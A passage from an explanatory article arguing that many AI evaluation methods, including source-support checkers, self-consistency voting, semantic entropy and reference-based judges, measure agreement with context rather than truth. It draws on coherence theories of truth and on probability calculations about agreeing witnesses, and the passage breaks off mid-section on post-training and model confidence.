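# Coherence with context mistaken for truth in AI alignment methods

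## What a check compares an answer with

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are true, so developers run automatic checks on them and use the scores to catch errors, rank models and train new ones. Many of these checks compare an answer only with other text: a document, the model's other answers, the arguments in a debate, or an answer written in advance.

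The first iPhone came out on June 29, 2007. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took retrieved passages about the phone, changed the release year to 1967 throughout, and asked a model when the phone was made. The model answered that it came out on "June 29, 1967" and cited two of the passages.

Suppose a developer now runs a support checker, a program that tests whether a source backs each claim, on this answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule for one such checker, built for a Google benchmark. An answer counts as "accurate" if the prompt, including the document in it, supports every claim that needs support. The answer 1967 passes because the passages contain it. An answer of 2007 would fail because the benchmark's rules don't allow a model to use outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document.

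Abbas and colleagues did not report a checker's verdict on the 1967 answer, and real checkers apply such rules unevenly. The researchers did run an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. It gave an average score of only 0.214 out of 1 to claims that the same iPhone-dating model had taken from edited passages and cited. A better classifier would score those claims higher, but it would also accept the 1967 answer more reliably.

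### Coherence and correspondence

Statements have coherence when they agree with one another or with the context. The context is everything a model or judge can work from: the question, documents, earlier messages, arguments, and a reference answer. A statement has correspondence when it agrees with how things are. The 1967 answer agrees with its passages but not with how things are.

Correspondence theorists hold that truth consists in a relation to reality, in the broad formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* (2002). Coherence theorists hold that a proposition is true because it fits together with a particular set of other propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* illustrates an objection that goes back to Bertrand Russell in 1907. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with some set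 of propositions, "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another, and coherence alone gives no reason to prefer the second. Coherence theorists reply that the relevant set contains only propositions that people actually believe, or would believe at the limit of inquiry.

That reply may save the theory, but it doesn't apply to the support checker, which compares an answer with whatever passages the search step returned. Nobody on either side of the philosophical dispute thinks that agreement with a few arbitrary passages makes a statement true.

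Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that coherence is the test of truth, and that truth must therefore consist in coherence, since nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches objective reality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test is infallible, and coherence may be a good but fallible test. A developer whose automatic check uses agreement to catch errors is in effect taking Rescher's position. How fallible the test is, and under what conditions, is then an empirical question.

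Checks also differ in how strongly an answer must agree with the context. In an example that Jacovi and colleagues put in the instructions for a judge model, the context is that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" contradicts it. "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is consistent with it, but the correct label is "unsupported" because nothing in the context entails it. A check for contradictions would accept that sentence and a check for entailment would reject it, but neither would test whether bananas are actually cheaper than apples.

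### Validity and soundness

Logicians make a similar distinction between valid and sound arguments. A premise is a statement that an argument or an answer takes for granted. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. The argument is valid but unsound, because its premises are false.

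A support checker tests whether the answer follows from the document, much as a test of logical validity checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It does not check whether the document is true. Jacovi and colleagues deliberately excluded that check in the instructions they chose for two of their three judge models: "You should not employ world knowledge unless it is truly trivial."

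A failed check doesn't prove an answer false either, since an unsound or invalid argument can have a true conclusion. A model that answered 2007 despite the edited iPhone passages would be right, even though the passages didn't support its answer.

### Models, judges and labels

A model can give different answers to the same question because its text is sampled. At each step, it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and one is drawn according to those probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Some runs produced KRAS G12C, which is correct, and others produced KRAS G12D.

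Stored knowledge, which papers often call parametric knowledge, is what a model can recall from training alone. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents for the question and the model answers from them. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the context disagrees with the model's stored knowledge, as it probably did with the iPhone.

A judge is a person or model that decides which answer is right or better. A reward model is a model trained, typically on judges' past choices, to score answers. Developers use its scores to select among answers or to train another model.

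An answer is faithful to the extent that the supplied source supports its claims, and factual to the extent that those claims are true. Models can be good at one and poor at the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models on keeping to a document and on answering factual questions from stored knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than OpenAI's o3 on the document task (69.9% to 36.2%) but worse on the questions (30.7% to 57.1%).

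Users often want an answer that is faithful to a text. A summary of a contract, for example, should contain the contract's terms, including the foolish ones. Experimenters therefore sometimes base the ground truth, the label they treat as correct, on what a text says. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) uses model-written passages with fabricated evidence for claims such as that wood is magnetic, and marks the fabricated answer as correct. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the correct answer to a question can depend on whether the user tells the model to use only the documents, prefer the documents, or prefer stored knowledge. An accuracy of 90% on such a benchmark doesn't show how many of the model's answers are true.

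Researchers usually grade an error detector by its AUROC, which *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) defines as the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Calculating AUROC requires labelling each answer right or wrong, and in that paper the labels again depend on a text, because an answer counts as correct when it and a reference answer entail each other.

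### The score and the world

Write $a$ for the answer, $c$ for the context and $w$ for the state of the world. A check computes a score

$$S(a, c),$$

while the truth of the answer is a function $T(a, w)$, equal to 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. The world does not appear in $S$. Hold the answer and the context fixed, change the world, and the score stays where it was. The 1967 answer would earn the same score from the same passages if Apple really had sold telephones in 1967. So $S$ can carry information about $T$ only through whatever ties $c$ to $w$, such as an editor who looked up the dates.

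For source support the relation is easy to work out. Suppose the checker makes no mistakes, and each answer simply repeats one statement from the document. Then

$$P(\text{answer true} \mid \text{pass}) = P(\text{statement in } c \text{ true} \mid \text{pass}).$$

If the answer instead follows from several statements together, the probability that all of them are true is a lower bound on the probability that the answer is true, because false premises sometimes lead to a true conclusion by luck. A stricter checker doesn't help with errors in the document in either case.

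A support check can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose an archive contains 100 dates, ten of them wrong, and models are asked one question about each date. A model that copies every date scores 100 on a perfect support check and gets 90 answers right. A second model copies the 90 correct dates and five of the wrong ones, but corrects the other five from stored knowledge. It scores 95 on the check and gets 95 answers right. A developer who selects or trains for the higher score ends up with the less accurate model.

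Some researchers state this limit themselves. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) counts a claim as supported when a judge model assigns a probability of at least 0.5 that the cited source entails it, and lists answer accuracy among the things it does not measure. The error arises when later readers take "supported" to mean "true".

### What each method compares

The same form fits methods that otherwise look quite different. What varies is the material that fills the place of $c$.

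| Method | What it compares the answer with | Falsehood it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The same model's other answers to the question | A wrong answer that the model gives every time |
| Training on agreement | The most common answer among the model's own samples | A wrong majority, which training then reinforces |
| Label fitting | The labels on other examples in the set | Labels that fit together and are wrong together |
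| Source support | A supplied document or cited passage | An error in the document |
| Debate | The arguments, and any text the debaters quote | A falsehood that the arguments do not expose to the judge |
| Reward model | Patterns learned from judges' past choices | A kind of falsehood that those judges tended to prefer |
| Reference-based judge | A reference answer | An error in the reference answer |

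Repeated sampling, training on agreement and label fitting all compare an answer with material from the model itself. Farquhar and colleagues built their detector to catch answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied the same measure to questions about popular misconceptions and concluded that the measure detects uncertainty, not incorrectness.

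Label fitting works on a whole set of examples at once. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels (true or false, say) that are logically consistent and mutually predictable, meaning that the model can readily infer each label from all the others. Nothing in that objective refers to the world, yet such methods can improve accuracy. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which puts debate in the same family, attributes the improvement to pretraining, in which a model first learns from a very large body of text. The search for coherence uses no labels, but the model that guides it has already learned from that text, so the paper calls the whole process semi-supervised. Pretraining therefore ties $c$ to $w$, but the tie is only as good as the text was on the subject in question.

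A reference-based judge relies on whoever wrote the reference to get the facts right. For the picture questions in their benchmark, Cheng and colleagues had people write a list of facts for each image, and a judge model compares answers with the list. The list for one Mexican locomotive gave 1949 as the year of introduction. A model answered that this type of locomotive dated from 1939 and that this one was built in 1945, and the judge marked a contradiction with the list. If the annotators had written down the wrong year, a correct answer would have lost the point in the same way.

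### Why developers use such checks

The simplest reason to compare an answer with more samples from the same model is that the truth is often unavailable. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method for new questions to which people might not know the answer, and a check that needs only more samples can run on any question.

Even where people could find the answer, checking every response by hand takes a lot of work. Jacovi and colleagues had human labels for 402 prompts and answers, which they used to choose instructions for their judge models. The leaderboard required verdicts on nine models' answers to 1,719 prompts. That is more than 15,000 answers, many of them long and each containing several claims to look up. Human annotators also disagree. Abbas and colleagues asked three annotators whether the figure in each of 120 answers came from the passages or from the model's memory, and any two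 of them agreed on only 75% to 81% of the items.

On some tasks, the model is better than the people who would grade it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives the example of identifying an author's gender from a writing sample. Models are far better at this than humans, and label fitting gave better results than human supervision. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and its researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system on work that its supervisors cannot reliably judge. Farquhar and colleagues present their detector as progress on part of this problem.

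These are also the tasks where it is hardest to tell whether a check works. To measure how closely $S$ follows $T$, a developer needs questions with known answers. Farquhar and colleagues used questions on trivia, general knowledge and life sciences, along with arithmetic word problems. To apply their result to questions that nobody can answer, a developer has to assume that the model makes the same kind of errors on them.

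## When agreement is evidence of truth

Some philosophers held that truth is coherence. Others claim only that coherence justifies belief, meaning that people have good reason to hold beliefs that support one another.

### Truth as coherence, and coherence as a reason to believe

Idealists readily accepted the first claim because they did not distinguish between beliefs and what makes them true. Few philosophers are idealists now. Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel, two logical positivists, argued differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their argument, people cannot get outside their own beliefs to compare a proposition with the facts, so they can know only that it coheres with their other beliefs.

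That is a point about knowledge, and a conclusion about truth requires a further step. According to Young's *Coherence, anti-realism and the vienna circle*, Neurath's circle supplied that step with its verification theory of meaning, which ties a sentence's meaning to how people could verify it. Anyone who rejects that theory can accept the point about knowledge and still think that a proposition might be true without fitting anyone's beliefs.

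Most modern coherentists stop at the second claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, they either accept the correspondence theory of truth or take the notion of truth for granted. The best-known example is Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). BonJour wanted to stop the regress in which every reason for a belief needs a further reason. He proposed that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, which is justified by being consistent, rich in inferential connections and short of unexplained anomalies.

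The isolation objection is that a system can have all these virtues and no contact with the world. A good novel is usually untrue, and Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, remarks that it may be far more coherent than reality. The objection about Jane Austen's death applies here too, since another system that contradicts the first could be just as coherent.

BonJour replied with an Observation Requirement. Some beliefs occur to people without inference, as when someone looks up and believes there is a red book on the desk. Under the requirement, a justified system must contain laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of these beliefs. If the beliefs really are reliable, they connect the system to the world. But a system can meet the requirement even when its laws are wrong and the beliefs are unreliable. Olsson also suspects that the requirement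 provides all the justification in BonJour's theory and coherence provides none.

Other coherentists were more open about giving observations some initial credibility. Paul Thagard's theory, for example, gives statements of observed results some acceptability of their own. Epistemologists call such positions weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen a belief that already has a little support but can't create support from nothing.

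### Lewis's witnesses

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued for weak foundationalism in 1946 with an example about witnesses. Several unreliable witnesses, who have not conferred, tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence. But false witnesses could each have told any of a great many stories, so they would probably have told different ones. In Lewis's words, "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely".

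Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely at the start. Each witness gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong answers at random. A witness therefore gives any particular wrong answer with probability 0.4/9, or about 0.044.

Suppose also that the witnesses are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one witness's report doesn't change the probability of another's. Their reports will still be correlated, as Olsson points out. If a fairly reliable witness names Smith, it is more likely that Smith did it, and so more likely that the next witness will name him too.

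Now $n$ witnesses all give the answer $a$. If $a$ is true, the probability of this is $0.6^n$. If some other answer is true, the probability is $(0.4/9)^n$, and there are nine such cases. The equal starting probabilities cancel, and Bayes's theorem gives

$$P(a \text{ true} \mid n \text{ agree on } a) = \frac{0.6^n}{0.6^n + 9\,(0.4/9)^n}.$$

The odds on $a$ start at 1 to 9, and each agreeing witness multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ (0.4/9), which is 13.5. The probability of $a$ is therefore 0.60 after one witness, 0.95 after two and 0.996 after three.

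Agreement can be evidence of truth even when each witness is usually wrong. If each is right with probability 0.2, the multiplier is 2.25, and five agreeing witnesses bring the probability to about 0.86. If each is right with probability 0.1, the same as random guessing, the multiplier is 1, and even a thousand agreeing witnesses leave the probability at 0.1.

### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

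BonJour thought agreement could be evidence of truth even if no witness was credible individually. As long as the witnesses are independent, he wrote, Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". But the arithmetic supports Lewis's view that agreement between such witnesses is not evidence of truth unless they have some individual credibility. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 for two witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different things.

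The idea of the proof is short. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two witnesses' reports that $A$ is true. If $E_1$ alone leaves the probability of $A$ where it was, the first witness must be equally likely to make that report whether $A$ is true or false. The same goes for the second witness. Each report therefore multiplies the odds by 1, conditional independence allows the two factors to be multiplied together, and

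$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = P(A).$$

Coherentists have questioned what "no credibility" means here. Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, considers a crime with ten suspects, each with a 0.1 chance of being guilty. On Roche's reading, BonJour requires only that a single report leave the claim at a probability of 0.5, no more likely true than false. But a report that raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5 is good evidence against Smith. If false reports are equally likely to name any of the nine innocent suspects, a second report naming Smith raises the probability to 0.9.

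Huemer later changed his mind about whether the proof refutes coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he argues that the point of requiring independence was to exclude witnesses who copy, and that a weaker condition does this. Given that the first witness asserts $A$, the second need only be more likely to assert it if $A$ is true than if $A$ is false.

Under the old definition of "no credibility", this condition absurdly implies that two witnesses provide evidence for $A$ when neither asserts it. Huemer therefore changed the definition as well. Under the new definition, a lone report has no credibility if $A$ keeps its original probability when one witness asserts it and the other does not.

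Olsson writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a critic could call this defence incomplete, because nobody has shown that agreement must raise the probability under the new conditions. But this can be shown in one step. Given the first report, $A$ is more probable if the second witness agrees than if the second does not, and if the second does not, the probability of $A$ is $P(A)$.

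Under this repair, though, the first report must already raise the probability of $A$ before the second witness speaks, because agreement raises it and a failure to agree leaves it unchanged. So Huemer's witnesses do have some credibility in Lewis's sense. The repair gives coherentists a consistent position, but it does not show that worthless sources can provide evidence. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

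Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, found a different gap in the proofs, which do not apply when testimonies also agree on incidental details. If two witnesses to a robbery both mention a green hat, that suggests they saw the same man, but it is also what we would expect if they had talked beforehand.

### Witnesses who copy

Return to the witnesses who are right with probability 0.6, and add a 0.3 chance that only one of them knows anything and all the others copy that one. Copiers always agree, and their shared answer is right with probability 0.6. The posterior becomes

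$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.6^n}{0.3 + 0.7\left[0.6^n + 9\,(0.4/9)^n\right]}.$$

| Agreeing witnesses | Answer true, if all are independent | Answer true, with a 0.3 chance of copying | Chance that they copied, given that they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

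When witnesses may have copied one another, agreement from a second witness makes the shared answer more likely to be right, but agreement from each later one makes it less likely. Independent witnesses who are each wrong 40% of the time all agree with probability 0.38 if there are two of them, 0.22 if there are three and 0.006 if there are ten, while copiers always agree. The longer the unanimous run, the more likely it is that the witnesses copied, and a copied answer has a 0.60 probability of being right, the same as a single witness's answer.

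In this example, agreement among nine of the ten witnesses is far better evidence than agreement among all ten. If one witness disagrees, they can't all have copied, so the majority answer is almost certainly right.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They took error rates from experiments in which witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time and, by their estimate, picked an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then assumed that a small share of line-ups are so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect starts with even odds of guilt and one line-up in a hundred is biased this way, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree unanimously. If one in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is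 lower with ten than with three. They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant whom all of them found guilty.

In *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a statistics blogger found it hard to believe that unanimous witnesses could be no better than a random guess, and suspected the model's assumptions. The result does depend on them. In this model, a biased line-up carries no information about guilt, so as more witnesses agree, the probability of guilt falls back to its starting value of 0.5. In the copying example it falls only to 0.60, because one witness did look. Gunn and colleagues note that if the faulty procedure kept a little accuracy, confidence would fall and then rise again towards certainty.

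### Errors that point the same way

Witnesses can make the same errors without any contact. Suppose each witness is right with probability 0.4. If errors are spread evenly over nine wrong answers, an answer given by one witness has a 0.40 probability of being right, which rises to 0.80 if two witnesses agree on it and 0.96 if three do. If everyone who errs gives the same tempting answer, an observer who doesn't know which answer that is should assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.23 instead. Agreement is then evidence against the shared answer, even though the witnesses are as accurate as before and still have no contact.

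Sources can also share an error by depending on one fact. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, imagine a murder inquiry with three sources. One says the murderer wore a butler's jacket, the second that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and the third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together. But if all three sources saw only the jacket, and two of them inferred the rest and reported that instead, their agreement is no evidence that the story is true. If the jacket was a disguise, all three reports could be wrong.

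### More coherent and less probable

Witnesses who give the same answer are a simple case. A theory of justification must also cover sets of different statements that support one another, where the link between coherence and truth is weaker.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true. In their example, a detective has good evidence that a Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the twin resolves the conflict, so the larger set of beliefs is more coherent. But it also contains one more claim that could be false, and adding a claim to a set can't raise the probability that every claim in it is true.

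Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted the proof but considered the truth of the individual beliefs rather than of the whole set. Cross (1999), in *Coherence and truth conducive justification*, argued that the proof doesn't apply to BonJour's theory, which concerns beliefs that someone actually holds and that have stayed coherent over time. Luc Bovens and Olsson gave the most damaging reply in 2002. They pointed out that Klein and Warfield had calculated how probable the statements were before anyone reported them, whereas the detective needs their probability given the reports.

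The difference can be large. Suppose Tweety is picked at random from 1,000 pets, of which 490 are birds that fly, 490 are other animals that cannot fly, 10 are bats, and 10 are birds that cannot fly, including 8 penguins. One source says that Tweety is a bird, a second that Tweety cannot fly, and a third that Tweety is a penguin. The sources are independent, and each is ten times as likely to make its report if the report is true as if it is false. Before any reports, the first two statements have a joint probability of 0.010 and all three have 0.008, as Klein and Warfield would predict. After the first two reports, the first two statements have a joint probability of 0.09. After the third report, all three statements have a joint probability of 0.44, so the more coherent set is now also the more probable one.

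### The impossibility results

That example leaves open whether more coherence always means more probability once the reports count as evidence. Answering this requires a measure of coherence, and philosophers have proposed many. A simple one divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. In Olsson's counterexample, two people who watched a die roll both say it came up one. On another occasion, 99 people say it came up one, and a hundredth says it came up one or two. The measure gives the pair a higher score, though the hundred reports are much more convincing.

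Bovens and Hartmann proved in a 2003 book that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true, even under assumptions that favour coherence. They assume that the sources are conditionally independent, equally reliable, and better than random but imperfect. They also assume that the degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements, and that any two sets can be ranked by it. When comparing two sets, they hold fixed the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that everything in the set is true.

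For a set of $n$ statements, let $a_i$ be the prior probability that exactly $i$ of them are false. Let $x$ be the chance that a source reports a statement if it is false, divided by the chance that it does so if it is true. Reliability is $1-x$. The probability that all the statements are true, given the reports, is then

$$P^* = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_nx^n}.$$

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three statements:

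| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $P^*$ at reliability 0.9 | $P^*$ at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With reliable sources, the main danger is that exactly one statement is false, which is more likely in the first set. With less reliable sources, the chance that two are false matters more, and that is higher in the second set. So which set is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are. A coherence score doesn't take reliability into account, so it ranks the sets the same way in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

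Olsson's 2005 theorem requires only two witnesses who make the same claim. The observer is unsure how reliable they are and learns about their reliability from what they say. The cases compared may differ in the claim's prior probability. For any measure of coherence that varies with that prior, there is a starting level of trust in the witnesses at which the more coherent case is less probable.

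Huemer rejects several of the assumptions. If one witness says $A$ twice, the contents are the same as when two witnesses each say it once, yet only the second case looks like support by coherence. So coherence can't depend on contents alone. Huemer adds that a fair comparison should hold fixed the prior probability of each separate statement as well as that of the whole set, and that the proof of the theorem then fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if enough is held fixed, coherence will lead to truth by definition. Bovens and Hartmann instead drop the assumption that any two sets can be ranked. On their account, one set is more coherent than another only if it does better at every level of reliability, so some pairs have no ranking.

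Coherence may still be the good but fallible test that Rescher described. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually more probable under almost all established measures of coherence. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably the best guide when more direct evidence is missing.

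### The two conditions

The theorems show that no general rule can rank different stories by how coherent they are. They don't undermine Lewis's calculation, in which several sources answer one question and the observer knows how accurate they are. That calculation and a majority vote among a model's samples depend on the same two conditions.

The first condition is that each source is somewhat reliable on its own, meaning that it is more likely to give an answer if that answer is true than if it is false. How reliable the sources are also matters. Lewis sometimes wrote as if any positive degree of reliability would be sufficient, given enough agreement. Olsson objects that nobody can tell how much agreement is enough without knowing how reliable the sources were to begin with.

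The second condition is that the sources do not share errors, whether through copying, a common origin or a common misconception. This is a matter of degree, and Olsson notes that a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it.

Agreement alone can't show how often each source is wrong or whether the sources tend to be wrong on the same questions. Ten matching reports could come from ten observers or from one observer and nine copyists. Measuring either one requires questions with known answers.

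## Checking a model against its own repeated answers

A developer who has no reference answer can ask a model the same question many times and check whether the answers agree. By Lewis's argument, agreement is strong evidence that the answer is correct if the model is fairly reliable on that question and its samples don't share errors. The second condition is doubtful because every sample comes from one model trained on one body of text.

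### Majority voting

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the simplest method, self-consistency, in 2022. A developer prompts a model to reason step by step, samples several responses and keeps the most common final answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* that this voting brought substantial gains over greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next piece of text and so gives one fixed answer.

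Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one in 60% of its samples. A majority of five samples is right with probability 0.68, and a majority of 25 with probability 0.85. If the model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples, those probabilities fall to 0.32 and 0.15. Voting finds the answer the model gives most often, so it raises accuracy on questions where that answer is true and lowers it on the others.

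*Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024), a survey, proposes a hypothesis called "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness", but it also gives examples where a model's most common answer is wrong. When asked five times how many full stops there are in the string ".!..!..!", which contains five, GPT-4o answered 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The smaller Llama-3-8B answered 5 once and 3 four times, so a majority vote would have rejected the only correct answer.

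The model doesn't see its earlier answers, so it can't copy them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether independent draws could explain the agreement on wrong answers. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often a model gives each wrong answer. They then simulated independent draws at those rates and compared the results with a run they had held back. In five models with public weights, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

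For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Those samples came from many people who each wrote their own prompts. Letting the model's preferences vary from run to run was more than enough to account for the rest.

Independent samples can therefore share an error. Taking more of them gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to say, but doesn't correct the error they share.

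### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Voting works only if a program can count matching answers, which it can't do with a biography. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, handles longer text. A developer takes one passage from the model, samples several more from the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the first passage against the others. Sentences that the other samples don't support get a high error score.

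According to *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), checking a model against its own repeated answers assumes that if the model knows a fact, its answers should agree on it. On this assumption, disagreement points to likely hallucinations, meaning statements the model has made up.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, turns disagreement into a single number. A developer samples several answers to a question. An entailment model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If $p_k$ is the share of probability in cluster $k$, then

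$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

In the simplest version, $p_k$ is just the fraction of samples in the cluster. Suppose a model answers two questions five times each:

| Question | Samples | Entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the drug sotorasib target? | 3 say KRAS G12C, 1 says KRAS G12D, 1 says EGFR | −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.95 | Right |
| Which widely used structural metal is the lightest? | 5 say aluminium | −(1 log 1) = 0 | Wrong (it is magnesium) |

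A detector that flags high entropy would flag the correct answer about the drug and pass the false one about the metal.

If a model's repeated answers agree on every question, the entropy is always zero and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic Energy* that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets were wrong. They replaced the probabilities with the raw scores a model computes them from, because those scores also reflect how familiar the material is. This raised the AUROC on the unanimous answers of two models to between 0.59 and 0.67, which is still weak.

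### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the largest study of unanimous errors, *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they took a model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely piece of text, and 0.5 is fairly low. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers entailed one another, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

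They counted both kinds in nine models from two families, on the science questions of SciQ and the trivia questions of TriviaQA. These are the TriviaQA counts:

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
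| Qwen2.5, 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

(B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.)

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay stable or increase as models grow. This is true of the overall trend, but the largest Llama model made a fifth fewer of these errors than the 8B model. Inconsistent errors fell by more than half between the same two models. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but a check that relies on disagreement among a model's answers misses a larger share of them.

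The researchers looked into the causes of a few examples but couldn't establish them without the training data. The claim that aluminium is the lightest structural metal appears on many blogs and may have entered the training data from there. Another answer placed the earth between the moon and the sun at new moon, which is the arrangement at full moon.

They then tested four kinds of detector on each type of error, mixed with an equal number of correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROCs were:

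| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's text | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

A probe is a small classifier, trained on labeled answers, that estimates from a model's activations whether an answer is right. Of the three detectors that need no such training, semantic entropy was the best at finding inconsistent errors, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and both datasets. On self-consistent errors, its AUROCs were between 0.36 and 0.54.

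That collapse follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They selected wrong answers on which every sample agreed, so those answers have entropy close to zero, while some of the correct answers have higher entropy. An AUROC below 0.5 is therefore expected. The drops in the other three rows, on the same errors, are more informative because those detectors don't measure agreement between samples.

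*The Confidence Manifold* avoids this selection because its questions come from TruthfulQA, an existing set of questions about popular misconceptions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for three other small models. Wrong answers had higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped too much for the difference to be useful.

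### What post-training does to confidence

A base model has only been through pretraining. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave the answer's tokens (pieces of text) an average probability of at least 0.95.

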